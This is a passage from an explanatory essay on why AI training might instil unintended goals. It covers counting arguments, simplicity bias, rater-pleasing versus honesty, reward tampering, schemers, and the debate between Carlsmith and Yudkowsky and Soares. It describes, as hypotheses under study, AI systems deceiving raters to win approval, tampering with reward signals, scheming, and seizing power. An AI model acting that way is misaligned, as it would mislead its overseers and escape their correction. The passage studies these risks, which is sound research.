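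Sometimes information about which goal is intended is present, but training can't use it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and is the only way to turn it on. The reward arrives when the lamp lights up, so an observer could infer that the reward is for the light. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light will both press it as often as they can. Training scores only behaviour, so it can't favour either agent. Adding a few episodes in which the button is broken and the lamp can be lit another way would make the two agents behave differently.

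The paper also argues that complicated goals are hard to single out. For every objective that is easier to reach than the intended one, training must include a situation in which the two call for different behavior. If an objective's length in bits determines how easy it is to reach, the number of easier alternatives doubles with each bit added to the intended objective. An intended objective of 20 bits would have about a million shorter alternatives.

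This makes the problem look worse than it is, because one situation can rule out many rivals. If each new situation eliminates half of those that remain, 20 situations narrow a million rivals to about one. In the coin game, moving the coin once rules out "go right", "go to the end wall" and "go where the coin usually is". The more serious difficulty is a rival that no available situation rules out, or one that the training signal rewards more than the intended goal.

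Errors in the feedback create rival goals that fit the training data better than the intended goal does. Ngo and colleagues describe supervisors who regularly give reward on the basis of false beliefs. A system could then earn more reward by being as convincing as possible than by telling the truth. In this case, "what the raters approve of" is exactly what training rewards.

Suppose raters choose the wrong answer in 2% of comparisons, always for reasons a model could learn. A rule that follows the truth mispredicts those 2%, which adds about 0.14 bits per comparison to its total on the compression account. Even a model of the raters that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the rule about truth has the lower total after about 7,100 comparisons. A stronger preference for simple rules would delay the switch. The switch marks the upper edge of Wentworth's window, where the data become good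 enough to reveal how the feedback really works.

More capable models may reach that point sooner. Ngo and colleagues cite studies in which small language models often ignored false labels in their prompts, while larger ones detected the pattern and produced more falsehoods.

A perfectly correct reward doesn't rule out every rival goal either. An agent that wants the reward signal itself will do whatever the reward function rewards, as long as it can't tamper with the signal, so no ordinary training example would count against that goal. Developers could reveal the goal by giving the agent a chance to tamper, but if they missed the tampering, it would earn reward and strengthen the goal.

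### Counting goals

Another way to argue for unintended goals is to count them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that if training can't distinguish between a large number of objectives, most of the optimisers that do well in training will be misaligned, because each wrong objective is another way to be misaligned.

Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of all the functions that fit the training data of the small network with seven binary inputs, only about one in 220 billion gets at least 90% of the other inputs right. Judging by that count, we would expect the network to fail, yet networks with a strong simplicity bias did well on simple targets. A count gives a probability only if every function is equally likely, and training makes some functions far more likely than others.

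People who defend counting arguments often say they never assumed equal probabilities. They weight each goal by how simple it is or how easily training can reach it, and they believe most of the weight still falls on unintended goals. This position is coherent, but its conclusion depends on the weights rather than on the number of goals, and for goals the weights are guesses.

Carlsmith separates two claims about schemers that are easy to confuse. One is that schemers are likely as a group, because so many goals would lead a system to scheme. The other is that an individual schemer has a simpler algorithm than a system without such a goal. Either can be true without the other. A thousand unintended goals, each a hundredth as likely as the intended one, would together be ten times as likely as it, although each alone would be less likely. If each were a millionth as likely, the intended goal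 would be a thousand times as likely as all of them combined. To choose between such cases, we would need to know how much less likely the unintended goals are, as well as how many there are.

### Regular or chaotic

Writers also disagree about how predictable learned goals are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI systems with, in Carlsmith's summary, a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. They suggest that training may be chaotic enough that a second attempt would produce different preferences.

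Their critics see deep learning as much more regular. Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that paths of low loss connect the solutions of separate training runs, so these solutions don't lie in isolated valleys. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that independently trained networks organise their representations so similarly that parts of different networks can work together without further training if their representations are converted to a common format.

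Neither result shows that two networks will act alike in unfamiliar situations. Classifiers and maze agents that differed only in their random seeds sometimes behaved very differently on new tests. Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences quite well from the training history, though. Outcomes seem to be predictable when one feature is much easier or more useful than the others, and to depend on chance when several are about equally easy and useful.

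A regular process can still reliably produce the wrong goal, as it did in the coin game. But regularity is useful because developers can find such a failure in a small system, correct it by changing the training data, and expect the same correction to work in other systems. If the process is chaotic, successful experiments on one system are much weaker evidence about the next.

### Whether the argument proves too much

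Networks recognise objects on backgrounds they haven't seen and follow requests that nobody anticipated. Deep learning would be of little use if training usually replaced its target with an easily learned correlate that failed in new situations. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. "Follow instructions in English" would have fitted the training just as well. The broader goal may have been simpler because it has one fewer condition, in which case simplicity bias favoured the behaviour people wanted.

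Carlsmith thinks that pessimists often count only the evidence that alignment is hard, when they should learn from the successes too. They treated the erratic behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of similar incidents as a sign that it is easy. In November 2025, he wrote that models had misbehaved in pursuit of fairly understandable aims, such as finishing a task, and that he had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a truly alien goal.

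How much we should learn from the successes depends on which wrong goal we have in mind. Suppose we give three hypotheses about a model a probability of one third each: it values honesty, it wants approval, or it follows some crude pattern that happened to match honest answers in training. The model then gives an honest answer to an unfamiliar question that its users can check. It would almost certainly do this if it valued honesty or wanted approval, but might do it only 10% of the time if it followed the crude pattern. The probability of the crude pattern therefore falls from 33% to about 5%, while honesty and approval remain equally likely, at about 48% each. More successes of this kind can't separate those two. To do that, researchers would need cases in which the truth and the approved answer differ, and in which they know the truth but the model has reason to think they don't know it.

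The argument also leaves open how much harm an imperfect goal would do. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, draws a comparison with image classifiers. They make mistakes on adversarial images that no person would make, but many are reliable enough for practical use, even on inputs unlike their training data. A system whose task is to follow instructions safely might likewise have odd motives and still refuse to seize power in every situation it actually meets.

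He accepts a much stricter standard for a system that pursues its own long-term outcomes and optimises extremely hard for them, because even a slightly wrong goal could then lead to a world that people would consider almost worthless. He would rather developers not build such systems. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but when AI systems are smarter than people and have alien drives, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down opportunities for power.
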